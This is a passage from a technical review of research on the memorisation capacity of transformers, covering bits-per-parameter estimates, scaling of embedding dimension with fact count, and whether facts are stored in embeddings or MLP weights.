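|---|---|---|---|---|
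| Mahdavi and colleagues | a vector for each sequence | $d^2 N / T$ | 1, no MLP | linearly independent inputs |
| Kim and colleagues, 2023 | a label for each token | $T + \sqrt{TN}$ | $2T$ | well-separated tokens |
| Madden and colleagues | a distribution for each context | $MN$ | 1 | weights with unlimited precision |
| Kajitsuka and Sato | a label for each sequence | $\sqrt{N}$ | 1 | well-separated tokens, very precise weights |

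None of these theorems directly gives the number of facts a transformer can recall, because one fact can appear in a huge number of prompts. In the experiment with 1,024 facts, each prompt had 29 places filled from a set of 64 noise tokens, so each fact had more than $10^{55}$ possible prompts, too many to treat as separate sequences to memorise. The construction by Nichani and colleagues avoids this problem by using attention heads to remove the noise, so that all the prompts for a fact have the same key.

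### How √N parameters can hold N labels

As mentioned earlier, constructions with so few parameters don't break the limit set by information, because each parameter is extremely precise.

A single number can hold 1,000 yes-or-no labels as its binary digits. A deep network can extract the digit it needs, but if we round the number to 16 binary digits, we lose every label after the sixteenth. Kajitsuka and Sato's construction needs about $\sqrt{N}$ bits per parameter to store $N$ labels. For a million labels, that is roughly 1,000 parameters with 1,000 bits each, or a million bits in total. At 16 bits per parameter, any model would need at least 62,500 parameters to store them.

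The apparent conflict with theories that need about $N$ parameters disappears once we count bits. Nichani and colleagues' matrix memory uses only a logarithmic number of bits per parameter, so it needs more parameters to store the same information. This makes their results closer to practice, since language model parameters usually have 16 bits or fewer.

The same counting argument applies to a transformer of any depth. With $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each, it can't reliably hold more than about $Pb / \log_2 M$ random facts with $M$ equally likely answers. At 16 bits per parameter and 50,000 possible answers, the limit is about one fact per parameter.

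### Training learns the relation first

The constructions so far show only that suitable weights exist. Nichani and colleagues also studied whether gradient descent finds them, but to do so they had to remove the softmax from the attention head, make all embeddings orthogonal, and start from small, carefully balanced weights. They proved that the loss of this simplified model converges to zero, so it eventually learns every fact. The proof is of little use for estimating capacity, because it leaves out interference between embeddings.

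If there are many more subjects than relations, the model first learns during training which answers belong to each relation, regardless of the subject. When prompted for the capital of France, it gives each capital the probability it has across all countries. This is probably because each relation appears in many more prompts than each subject does, so the weights for relations grow faster.

An experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation shows this stage. The model starts by guessing among all 32 answers, with a loss of $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. The loss then falls to 3 bits and stays there for a while, as we would expect if the model were guessing among the 8 answers for the right relation. The model learns the individual facts only after this plateau, which brings the loss to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects here, so the behaviour also occurs outside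 its assumptions. Nichani and colleagues saw a similar plateau with softmax attention and random embeddings.

They call this a hallucination stage because the model gives plausible but wrong answers. In terms of the bound on bits, the model has learned the sets of possible answers but hardly any of the correct choices within them. Wrong answers of the right type can therefore come from too little training, even if the model has enough parameters to store all the facts.

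### Finite data and longer prompts

The convergence proof assumes unlimited data as well as orthogonal embeddings. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions but uses a simpler task. The prompt contains $T$ random tokens, and an extra vector marks one of them for the attention head. The model has to find the marked token and return its answer. There are $N$ possible tokens, each with a different answer, so the model has to learn $N$ associations from $n$ training prompts.

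The analysis covers three gradient steps, which update the value matrix, then the key-query matrix, then the value matrix again. The head begins by attending equally to all positions, so the marked token has a weight of only $1/T$, which reduces the useful part of the first step by a factor of $T$. The second step builds on the first and loses another factor of $T$. Longer prompts therefore make the mark much harder to learn. Noise also comes from random overlaps between embeddings, which more dimensions reduce, and from chance patterns in the data, which more prompts average out.

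For a model with attention only, they proved that learning succeeds if, up to logarithms,

$$d^2 \gtrsim \max\left( N,\; \frac{N^{2/3}\, T^{8/3}}{n^{4/3}} \right).$$

The first term is the capacity of the value matrix. The second comes from learning from limited data, and it depends on the product of the number of associations, the prompt length and the number of examples. The model also needs at least about $N \log N$ prompts, or some tokens might never appear marked in them.

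Suppose there are 10,000 associations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives:

| Tokens per prompt | Training prompts | Embedding dimension needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 460 |

A matrix with 10,000 parameters is enough when prompts are 100 tokens long. When prompts are 10,000 tokens long and the number of examples stays the same, the model needs as many dimensions as associations, so it gains nothing from non-orthogonal embeddings. Using a hundred times as much data removes most of this need for extra dimensions.

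The trade-off remains with an MLP. If the MLP's width is about $d^2$ and there are about as many training prompts as associations, the same 10,000 associations take about 10,000 MLP parameters for prompts of 10 tokens, but about a million for prompts of 100. With a million training prompts, 10,000 parameters are enough for the 100-token prompts too. A wider MLP can work with a smaller $d$, but it needs more parameters in total.

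Vural and colleagues checked these growth rates by running the three steps on models of different sizes. When the prompt length is about equal to the number of associations, the theory predicts that the size of the value matrix grows as $N^2$ with little data and roughly as $N^{1.3}$ with more. The measured exponents were 2.02 and 1.42. They measured the size at which accuracy reached 10 to 15%, so these experiments provide little evidence about the size needed for nearly perfect recall.

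Training the attention-only model for longer, with 16 passes over the data using Adam, a standard optimiser, brought the growth close to the best possible rate, even for long prompts and few examples. Smaller batches also helped. More data and shorter prompts still allowed smaller models, but the exact exponents depended on the training method.

They also proved a lower bound on the number of prompts needed by any method that only uses noisy versions of certain statistics of the untrained head's outputs. If $d^2$ is larger than $T$, such a method fails with fewer than about $NT/d^2$ prompts. This bound is weaker than the condition for the three-step method, but in both, a larger dimension reduces the number of prompts needed, which suggests that this trade-off is not just a result of stopping after three steps. Two transformers with the same number of parameters may therefore learn different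 numbers of facts if one had less data or longer, noisier prompts.

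## How many facts do trained transformers hold in practice?

Researchers measure the capacity of trained transformers mainly by calculating how many bits a model has stored about its training data or by searching for the largest set of facts it can recall. Most measurements that count all the parameters give between 2 and 4 bits per parameter after long training. One recent experiment found that the number of facts grows exponentially with the embedding dimension, which is compatible with these measurements only if we count the embedding parameters too.

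### Invented biographies

The best-known figure, 2 bits per parameter, comes from Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people. The wording and sentence order of each biography changed every time it appeared.

The average loss over such a text is a poor measure of stored facts, because much of the text consists of stock phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore used only the loss on the names and the attributes. In bits per person, the model has stored

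$$(27.3 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + (47.6 - \ell_{\text{attributes}}),$$

where $\ell_{\text{name}}$ and $\ell_{\text{attributes}}$ are the model's average losses, in bits, on a full name and on a person's complete set of attributes. A name drawn from 160 million possibilities contains 27.3 bits. The attributes contain 47.6 bits, one more than the 46.6 calculated earlier, because each person also has a random pronoun.

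Even a perfect model can't know whose biography comes next, so with 10 million people its loss on the names is at least 23.3 bits per name, which leaves 4 bits per name to learn. The whole data set then contains about 516 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with about 255 million parameters on it, which would have to store about 2 bits per parameter to learn everything. The training took 8.5 days on 64 GPUs.

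When each person had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, models learned nearly all of it. The result was the same for deep and shallow models, except that one-layer models did slightly worse. It also held when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of attributes per person, the length of the answers and the number of possible answers. When each person had appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

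An exposure is one occurrence of a fact, so 1,000 exposures don't require 1,000 passes over the data. A single pass over a large collection of web pages might include the capital of the United States a million times and the birthday of a minor politician only once.

The models could also use what they had stored, answering questions in the test described earlier nearly as well as they completed the original biographies. Only the models right at the limit lost some accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2.

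### Random sequences

Morris and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using data with no facts or grammar. Each training sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence contained 704. They calculated how much a model had stored by subtracting its total loss on the training set from the number of bits in that set.

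"How much do language models memorize?" measures capacity by training models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of different sizes. The stored information increased with dataset size and then levelled off, and the paper takes the highest value as the model's capacity. With 16-bit numbers, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter over 16 combinations of width and depth, with individual models ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. With 32-bit numbers, the average rose to only 3.83, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

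Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights of their trained models to 8 bits hardly affected capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Their models therefore stored facts at about a quarter of the theoretical limit for 8-bit weights.

Random sequences may have given a higher figure than biographies for several reasons. Models trained on biographies also have to learn how the sentences work, which doesn't count towards the stored facts. The amount of training also differed. Each model trained by Morris and colleagues processed about two billion sequences, so each sequence in a set of 100,000 came up about 20,000 times. The model they examined most closely had still not reached its capacity by the end of training on sets of 4 and 8 million sequences.

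Other experiments with random data have found fewer than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) used keys made of two numbers and paired each key with a random number between 1 and 512. A two-layer transformer recalled 80% of the pairs and stored 2.9 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Its models were tiny, though, and the smallest stored fewer than 5,000 bits in total.

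### Counting facts instead of bits

We usually don't know how many bits a real fact contains, but we can count how many facts a model recalls. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a commercial table of 10 million companies with 22 columns, such as founding date, legal representative and longitude. They turned the entries into prompts and counted a fact as stored if the model produced the exact value. They defined a model's capacity as the size of the largest set of facts of which it could recall at least 95%.

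For a fixed number of passes over the data, capacity grew linearly with the number of non-embedding parameters. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million such parameters predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. The relationship was also linear for facts from Wikidata, a public database. Extrapolating from the Wikidata results, Lu and colleagues estimated that storing all of Wikidata, which they put at 15 billion facts, would take 100 passes and a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact.

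Capacity also increased with the number of passes, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models stored almost nothing accurately. To test whether the plateau was a real limit, the experiment included a model trained on 10% more facts than the estimated maximum, which still failed to reach 95% after 3,000 passes. The straight lines come from runs of 50 to 200 passes, so they describe models that had not reached full capacity.

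Härmä, Pietrasik and Wilbik (2024), in *Empirical Capacity Model for Self-Attention Neural Networks*, measured how capacity depends on the number of heads and the embedding dimension. They froze the embeddings and the output layer, and trained the rest to predict the last token of random sequences from the tokens before it. The heads had 128 dimensions each. For a single layer and sequences of $T$ tokens, the number of recalled sequences was approximately

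$$d \left( \frac{145.27}{T^{\,1.29 - 0.13H} + 0.13} + 0.20 \right),$$

up to a maximum that depends on $H$. With $d = 256$ and $T = 32$, the formula gives about 720 sequences for one head and 2,600 for four. Four heads also have four times as many attention parameters, so capacity grows slightly more slowly than the number of these parameters. Longer sequences are harder to store. If $T = 128$, one head recalls only about 185.

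The maximum in the formula is less informative because it mostly reflects the size of the data set. There were only 16,000 sequences to learn, and the fitted maximum is higher than that for two or more heads.

The formula implies well under 0.1 bits per attention parameter, far less than in the other experiments. This is probably due in part to the frozen embeddings, which could not store anything about the sequences. *On Memorization and Generalization in Compact Transformers* offers the formula as a practical guide to choosing small models, for example for medical devices.

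### The smallest model that recalls everything

In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues fixed the set of facts and looked for the smallest embedding dimension at which a one-layer transformer could recall all of them, rather than fixing the model and adding facts.

The facts were random triples with three relations. Each of the $S$ subjects was a single token, and the answer to each of the $3S$ questions was a random token from the same set. The prompt contained only the subject and the relation. The 11 data sets ranged from 45 facts about 15 subjects to 49,920 facts about 16,640 subjects. The model had one attention head and used the same embedding table for its input and output.

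A model passed if it answered every question correctly for 50 consecutive training steps within a limit of 40,000 steps. Every step used all the facts. Basareh and colleagues also searched automatically for good training settings, such as the learning rate and the schedule for decreasing it. They tried 60 combinations for each of two types of schedule, with three random seeds per combination.

The smallest dimension increased from 3.3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920 (averaged over the seeds). The best fit, with a natural logarithm, was

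$$d = 2.756 \log(N + 80.6) - 10.09 .$$

To compare this formula with others, they tested whether each curve missed the measurements by more than the differences between seeds could explain. A p-value below 0.05 means that it did.

| Type of curve | Best fit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm with offset | $2.756 \log(N + 80.6) - 10.09$ | 0.67 |
| Plain logarithm | $2.17 \log N - 5.39$ | 0.0009 |
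| Power law | $1.38\, N^{0.259}$ | 0.00003 |
| Straight line | $0.000483\, N + 6.30$ | below $10^{-14}$ |

Adding an offset to the power law did not help. The largest data sets ruled out the power law, which also fits the data up to 6,240 facts. In a separate experiment, Basareh and colleagues fixed the dimension and looked for the largest set of facts the model could hold. The logarithm with an offset was again the only curve that passed, with a p-value of 0.085.

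The result depended strongly on the training settings. With only the learning rate and batch size tuned, the required dimension grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$, so the number of parameters outside the embeddings grew as about $N^{1.5}$, faster than the number of facts. When training used random batches, a single unlucky batch could also undo much of the progress and make a model look too small. The number of steps needed for perfect recall rose steeply near the smallest possible dimension.

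They repeated the experiment with OLMo-3, a more recent architecture, on up to 6,240 facts. OLMo-3 needed only 6 dimensions for the largest set, compared with about 14 for the GPT-2-style model. Both a logarithm and a power law fit this shorter series.

### Why the logarithm agrees with a constant number of bits

This model's embedding table gets a new row for every new subject, so the table grows with the data even if the required dimension grows only logarithmically. The logarithmic growth therefore doesn't show that a slightly wider transformer could hold vastly more facts.

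Take the largest data set, with 49,920 facts about 16,640 subjects. The smallest model had $d = 19$, which gives

- $12d^2 + 15d = 4{,}617$ parameters outside the embedding table,
- $(16{,}640 + 3) \times 19 \approx 316{,}000$ parameters in the embedding table, and
- $49{,}920 \times \log_2 16{,}640 \approx 700{,}000$ bits of facts.

If we leave the embedding table out of the parameter count, the model seems to store about 152 bits per parameter, which is impossible with 16-bit or even 32-bit numbers. Including the table brings the figure down to about 2.2 bits, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's. Most of the information must therefore be in the embeddings.

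The logarithm follows almost directly from a constant number of bits per parameter. With three relations, there are $3S$ facts, each containing $\log_2 S$ bits. If nearly all the parameters are in the table, there are about $Sd$ of them. At $c$ bits per parameter, we need

$$c\,Sd \approx 3S \log_2 S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \approx \frac{3}{c} \log_2 S .$$

The number of subjects cancels, leaving only the logarithm. For smaller data sets, we also have to count the parameters outside the table. If we assume 2.2 bits per parameter throughout, we get nearly the same dimensions as the fitted formula, except for small data sets:

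| Facts | Measured $d$ | Fitted logarithm | 2.2 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 18.8 |

Basareh and colleagues calculated that the total bits per parameter rise from 0.72 for the smallest data set to between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest, and their tests favoured curves that level off. If the fitted logarithm continued to hold for increasingly large data sets, the figure would approach 1.6. In this experiment, the same models therefore show both exponential growth with the dimension and roughly linear growth with all parameters.

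Another of their experiments used a smaller table. It kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 subjects and one relation with 96 subjects and 96 relations, which reduced the vocabulary by a factor of 48. The table was then too small for the facts, so the rest of the model had to grow from 522 parameters to about 25,000, and the required dimension rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the model's capacity fell only from 2.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter.

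The earlier figures of 2 and 3.6 bits included embeddings, so they don't conflict with 2.2 bits. Basareh and colleagues do see a disagreement, which they attribute mainly to short training and limited tuning, and their narrower search shows that both matter.

### Adding layers

Basareh and colleagues measured how the largest set of facts a model can hold changes with the number of layers, using models with $d = 8$. Capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers. Both a logarithm and a power law with an exponent of 0.65 fit the data, but their tests ruled out a straight line.

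As with the dimension, the embedding table explains much of this. From their measurements, we can calculate:

| Layers | Facts | Parameters outside the table | Parameters in the table | Bits per parameter, all counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 888 | about 2,000 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 1,760 | about 4,200 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 3,504 | about 6,900 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 6,992 | about 8,800 | 2.1 |
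| 16 | 4,850 | 13,968 | about 13,000 | 1.9 |

A 16-layer model holds less than 7 times as many facts as a one-layer model, but it has only about 9 times as many parameters in total. Each fact in the larger set also contains more bits, because there are more possible answers, so the stored information grows almost in proportion to the total number of parameters.

The decline from 2.4 to 1.9 bits may come from training. Models with several layers typically needed 77–91% of the available steps, while one-layer models needed 51%, so more steps might have increased the capacity of the deeper models. The deeper models were also less stable. About 10% of eight-layer runs reached perfect recall and then lost it, compared with 3% of one-layer runs.

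### How the method changes the result

| Study | Data | What counts as recalled | Parameters counted | Exposures per fact or sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented biographies | bits from the loss, no threshold | all, except embeddings of unused tokens | 1,000 or 100 | 2 or 1 bits per parameter |
| Morris and colleagues | random sequences | bits from the loss, no threshold | all | about 2 billion divided by the number of sequences | about 3.6 bits per parameter |
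| Lu and colleagues | company records, Wikidata | at least 95% of facts | without embeddings | 50 to 200 | linear growth |
| Nichani and colleagues | random facts among noise | at least 99% of facts | attention and MLP | not fixed | linear growth |
| Basareh and colleagues | random triples | 100% of facts | with and without embeddings | up to 40,000 | $d$ grows with $\log N$; about 2.2 bits per parameter in all |

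The recall threshold makes less difference than one might expect. If a memory may get a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers wrong, the minimum number of bits per fact is

$$\log_2 M - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 (M - 1),$$

where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon) \log_2 (1-\varepsilon)$. With 16,640 possible answers, a threshold of 99% saves only about 2% of the bits compared with perfect recall, 95% saves 7%, and 90% saves 13%. With only two possible answers, though, 95% would save 29%.

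These are theoretical minimums, and a trained model may store more, because the last few facts can take a very long time to learn. Härmä and colleagues compared the size of the largest set a model could recall perfectly with the number of sequences it could recall from a much larger set. After they subtracted lucky guesses, the two numbers were similar for small embedding dimensions, but for larger ones the model recalled fewer sequences from the large set.

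The number of times a model sees each fact can change how much it stores by a factor of two, as with the biographies, or by much more if training stops very early. Architecture also matters more when training is short. Allen-Zhu and Li found little difference between GPT-2 and the newer LLaMA and Mistral designs after 1,000 exposures. After 100, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as the newer designs, because their gated MLPs took longer to train.

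The estimate of bits stored per parameter depends most on which parameters are counted. In Morris and colleagues' smallest model, the embedding table accounts for about 80% of the parameters, and leaving it out of the count would raise the estimate from 3.9 to 21 bits per parameter. For their 6.9-million-parameter model, the estimate would rise only from 3.7 to 4.0.

But counting every embedding can also be misleading. The smallest model of Lu and colleagues had 20.1 million parameters, of which only 0.6 million were outside the embeddings, because its Qwen design has a very large vocabulary. Many of these tokens may hardly occur in company records. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the embeddings of tokens that occurred in their data, which gave their version of small GPT-2 88 million parameters instead of the usual 124 million.

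Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative MLPs in each layer and use only a few for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time. An ordinary model with the same total number of parameters had only 1.3 times their capacity. Counting only the active parameters would give the mixture-of-experts models an apparent capacity of more than 15 bits per parameter.

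### From random data to natural text

Real facts, unlike random ones, often follow from other facts, and a model that exploits this could store more of them in the same number of bits. Basareh and colleagues tested this with symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", where half the facts determine the other half. They also used relations that combine two others, such as a mother's parent. In both cases, with 360 or more facts, models needed fewer dimensions than they did for random facts.

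Lu and colleagues found less benefit from related facts on real data. A model that learned facts in both directions, such as from a company to its registration number and from the number to the company, recalled about as many as when each direction covered different companies. It also gained nothing when some facts could be calculated by subtracting others, such as the difference in longitude between two companies. Only closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and type code, were easier to learn together.

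Training may explain part of this difference. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the advantage of structured facts disappeared. Lu and colleagues tuned only the learning rate for each model, so better settings might have let their models use more regularities in the facts.

Pretrained models also memorise familiar material more easily. *Memorization for Good* (2023) trained language models to reproduce a message by adjusting only a small number of parameters. News was easier to memorise than medical abstracts, which were easier than random words. What the models had already learned about news presumably reduced the amount they had to store.

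But the other text in ordinary training data can reduce how many useful facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies that appeared 100 times each with seven times as much text about other people, most of whom appeared only once. The model's capacity for the repeated biographies fell by a factor of 20. When the additional text was about the same 1,000 people over and over, it did no harm. Putting a special token before each useful biography shrank the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so putting a reliable website's name before its text might also help.

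Morris and colleagues repeated their measurements with passages from the web, counting only information that a reference model trained on more text couldn't supply. As the training set grew, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. After that, they memorised less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. With enough training data, they reproduced the endings of training passages no more often than the endings of passages outside the training data, so any exact reproduction came from general patterns rather than from storing that passage.

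Training on random data therefore gives a useful estimate of how many bits a model can hold, but not of how many natural facts those bits represent. The estimate isn't a strict upper bound, because a model might store more with better training.

Allen-Zhu and Li used the figure of 2 bits per parameter to estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Lu and colleagues' estimate for Wikidata is much less optimistic. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters could hold about 133 bits for each of Wikidata's 15 billion facts, but picking one answer out of a billion takes only 30 bits. At 30 bits per fact, 225 billion parameters would be enough, or 450 billion at the 1 bit per parameter found for 100 exposures.

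*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses how many facts a model knows to estimate its parameter count when the developer hasn't published it. It cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. For a model known to hold a trillion bits of facts, that range alone would put the size between 250 and 500 billion parameters.

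## Which part of a small transformer holds the facts?

In the smallest models that recalled every fact, the parameters outside the embedding table were far too few to hold the information. Most of the theory, however, places the facts in those parameters. Bietti and colleagues and Nichani and colleagues treat an embedding as an arbitrary label, so the attention or MLP weights have to work as a lookup table. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a recent example, assumes that all embeddings are at right angles to each other and uses an MLP built in advance to return the stored answer when given the sum of two embeddings.

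Training could also store the facts in the embeddings. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) call this geometric memory in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. In a lookup table, the score of answer $b$ for token $a$ is $e_b^\top W e_a$, and $W$ stores the pairs. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is just $e_b \cdot e_a$, so tokens that belong together must have similar vectors. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers to name the neighbours of each node in a graph. The learned embeddings reflected how far apart two nodes were, even if they had never occurred together in training, although a table of neighbours doesn't directly contain these distances.

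The models learned the geometry even when a lookup table would have been just as compact, so lack of space doesn't explain why they learned it. In a much simpler model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training favours the broadest patterns in the graph, but they leave the question open for transformers.

Embeddings can reflect the structure of a graph. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues found in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that trained embeddings can also hold random facts, which have no such structure.

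### A selector for two relations

In the paper's task, each of $S$ subjects has one answer for each of $R$ relations. All relations share the same $S$ possible answers, and no two subjects have the same answer for the same relation. Theorem 4.1 shows that a one-layer transformer with a small MLP can recall all $SR$ facts with an embedding dimension of order $R \log S$.

The proof gives each answer a code of $6 \log_2 S$ numbers, each of them $+1$ or $-1$. A subject's embedding is the list of its $R$ answers' codes, followed by a zero. A relation's embedding is all zeros except for the last entry, which is the relation's number. The dimension is therefore

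$$d = 6R \log_2 S + 1 .$$

(The theorem itself has a 4 where the proof has a 6. The constant only affects how different the codes are from each other.)

Take Ada again, who comes from Paris and works in Rome. To keep the example small, we use codes of two numbers: $(1, 1)$ for Paris, $(1, -1)$ for Rome, $(-1, 1)$ for Oslo and $(-1, -1)$ for Madrid. Home town is relation 1 and workplace is relation 2, so the embeddings are

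$$e_{\text{Ada}} = (1, 1 \mid 1, -1 \mid 0), \qquad e_{\text{workplace}} = (0, 0 \mid 0, 0 \mid 2).$$

The attention layer adds them up to $(1, 1 \mid 1, -1 \mid 2)$. The MLP now has to keep the second block and delete the first. If the last entry is $j$, it computes $f_\ell = 2\,|\ell - j|$ for each block $\ell$ and replaces every number $z$ in that block with

$$\text{ReLU}(z - f_\ell) - \text{ReLU}(-z - f_\ell),$$

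where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. For block 2, $f_2 = 0$ and $z$ stays the same. For block 1, $f_1 = 2$, so both terms are zero whether $z$ is $1$ or $-1$. Adding up the blocks leaves $(1, -1)$, which gives Rome a score of 2, Paris and Madrid 0, and Oslo $-2$.

This MLP contains no information about Ada. If she changes jobs, we only have to change her embedding. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the last step of the selector needs about 2,300 neurons, while a lookup table with one neuron per fact would need 65,536.

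The selector can also be built from attention heads instead of an MLP. Ravfogel and colleagues give a construction with $R$ heads, where each head copies one block and is active only for its own relation. If every fact has its own answer, the model doesn't need a selector. We can then define each answer's vector as the sum of its subject's vector and its relation's vector, and attention produces it by adding the two. The subjects' embeddings are then arbitrary labels again, and the facts are in the answers' vectors.

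None of this reduces the total number of parameters much, because the embedding table has $S$ rows of $d$ numbers. It does reduce computation, because the model reads only one row of the table for each token, whereas every token has to pass through the whole MLP.

### Learned and frozen embeddings

To test whether training produces such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. The prompt contained only the subject and the relation, and attention gave every position the same weight. The transformers used an ordinary MLP with $4d$ neurons. In a control, they froze the subjects' input embeddings at random values and trained everything else.

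With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall with any of these numbers of relations. With frozen embeddings, the model needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. These thresholds are approximate because only six dimensions were tested, from 32 to 768.

Counting bits suggests that the MLP in the smaller models can't hold the facts. In one run with 16 relations, a model with learned embeddings and $d = 64$ got 99% of the answers right. The 65,536 facts contain about 690,000 bits, and an MLP of this size has $8d^2 = 32{,}768$ parameters, so it would have to store about 21 bits per parameter. Trained transformers usually store between 2 and 4. If we also count the parameters in the input and output embeddings, the figure falls to about 1.2.

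In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of relations at 8, varied the number of subjects $S$ from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest dimension $d$ that gave 95% accuracy at each $S$. With learned embeddings, this dimension grew with the logarithm of $S$. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to $S$ if the MLP always had 64 neurons, and to $\sqrt{S}$ if it had $4d$. An MLP with 64 neurons has $128d$ parameters and one with $4d$ neurons has $8d^2$, so in both cases the size of the MLP grew in proportion to the number of facts, as we would expect from a lookup table.

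### Reading and changing the embeddings

If a subject's embedding contains its answers, a linear readout should be able to recover them. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues fitted a readout that maps a subject's embedding to the vector of the right answer, then tested it on subjects not used in the fitting. The readouts were almost always right when the model had enough dimensions to store the facts, but they were no better than chance when the embeddings were frozen.

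The answers for different relations can share dimensions in the trained embeddings, as long as a linear map can still separate them. The embeddings therefore don't need a separate block for each relation. With $d = 128$ and 16 relations, each block would have only 8 dimensions, compared with 72 in the proof. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the embeddings as superpositions of the answers' vectors.

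A readout shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. They therefore changed the subject's vector and observed the effect on the model's answers. If $W_r$ is the readout for relation $r$, the smallest change that replaces the old answer with a new one is

$$\delta = W_r^{+} (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}),$$

where $W_r^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix without one has. If we make this change to Ada's workplace, the model should name the new city as her workplace and still give the same home town. They measured how often the queried answer changed as intended and how often the other answers stayed the same, and combined the two by taking the square root of their product. A change that always works but also ruins every other answer gets a score of zero.

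The scores were high whenever the model had enough dimensions, but the method needed some tuning. Small errors in the weakest directions of $W_r$ become large in the pseudoinverse, so Ravfogel and colleagues kept only the strongest directions. They tried keeping different numbers of them and reported the best result.

### Giving a frozen MLP new facts

The most direct test asks whether an MLP trained on one set of facts also works for another. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model and drew a new random table of answers. They then calculated a new embedding for each subject, without any training, by looking for a vector $e$ that gives the new answers in all the readouts at once:

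$$W_r\, e = v_{\text{new answer for } r} \qquad \text{for every relation } r .$$

A lookup table for the old facts should not give the new answers, while a selector should work as before. The frozen MLP answered many of the new questions correctly, with accuracy the paper calls "substantial". Even an ideal selector would probably make some errors, because the formula has $Rd$ equations for only $d$ unknowns and can usually satisfy them only approximately. The MLP could also still store some facts.

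If they had trained the new embeddings instead of calculating them, success on the new facts would not have shown that the MLP was a selector. When they trained new embeddings for a control model, whose MLP did hold the old facts, that model also learned the new facts well in some settings. Training can find inputs for which even a lookup table happens to return the desired answers.

In the control group, the calculated embeddings performed near chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation relies on readouts that don't work for frozen embeddings.

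### Wrong answers about the right subject

If a subject's answers share the same few dimensions, they should interfere with each other when there isn't enough room. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 16 relations and models too small to hold all the facts. Most wrong answers were true of the same subject but belonged to a different relation, such as Ada's home town instead of her workplace.

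| Embeddings | $d$ | Accuracy | Errors that are another answer of the same subject | Median rank of the right answer, when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 13 |
| learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 2 |
| frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
| frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

By chance, only about 0.4% of errors would be of this kind. With $d = 48$, the model gave an average probability of 36% to the right answer and 34% to the subject's other 15 answers combined. Only about 3% of errors were confusions between subjects with similar embeddings.

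At similar accuracy, the models with frozen embeddings made this mistake less often, but still far more often than chance. They probably still make it because a lookup table receives the sum of a subject embedding and a relation embedding, so the keys for two facts about Ada both include her embedding.

These errors are the opposite of those in the hallucination stage that Nichani and colleagues found, where the answer had the right type but belonged to another subject. Here, all relations share the same set of possible answers, so knowing the relation alone doesn't narrow down the answer.

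### An old MLP with newer attention weights

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used data without subjects or relations and came to a different conclusion about the MLP. They generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits and trained transformers to predict each bit from the ones before it. The frequency of a sequence was inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common one appeared 1,000 times as often as the thousandth.

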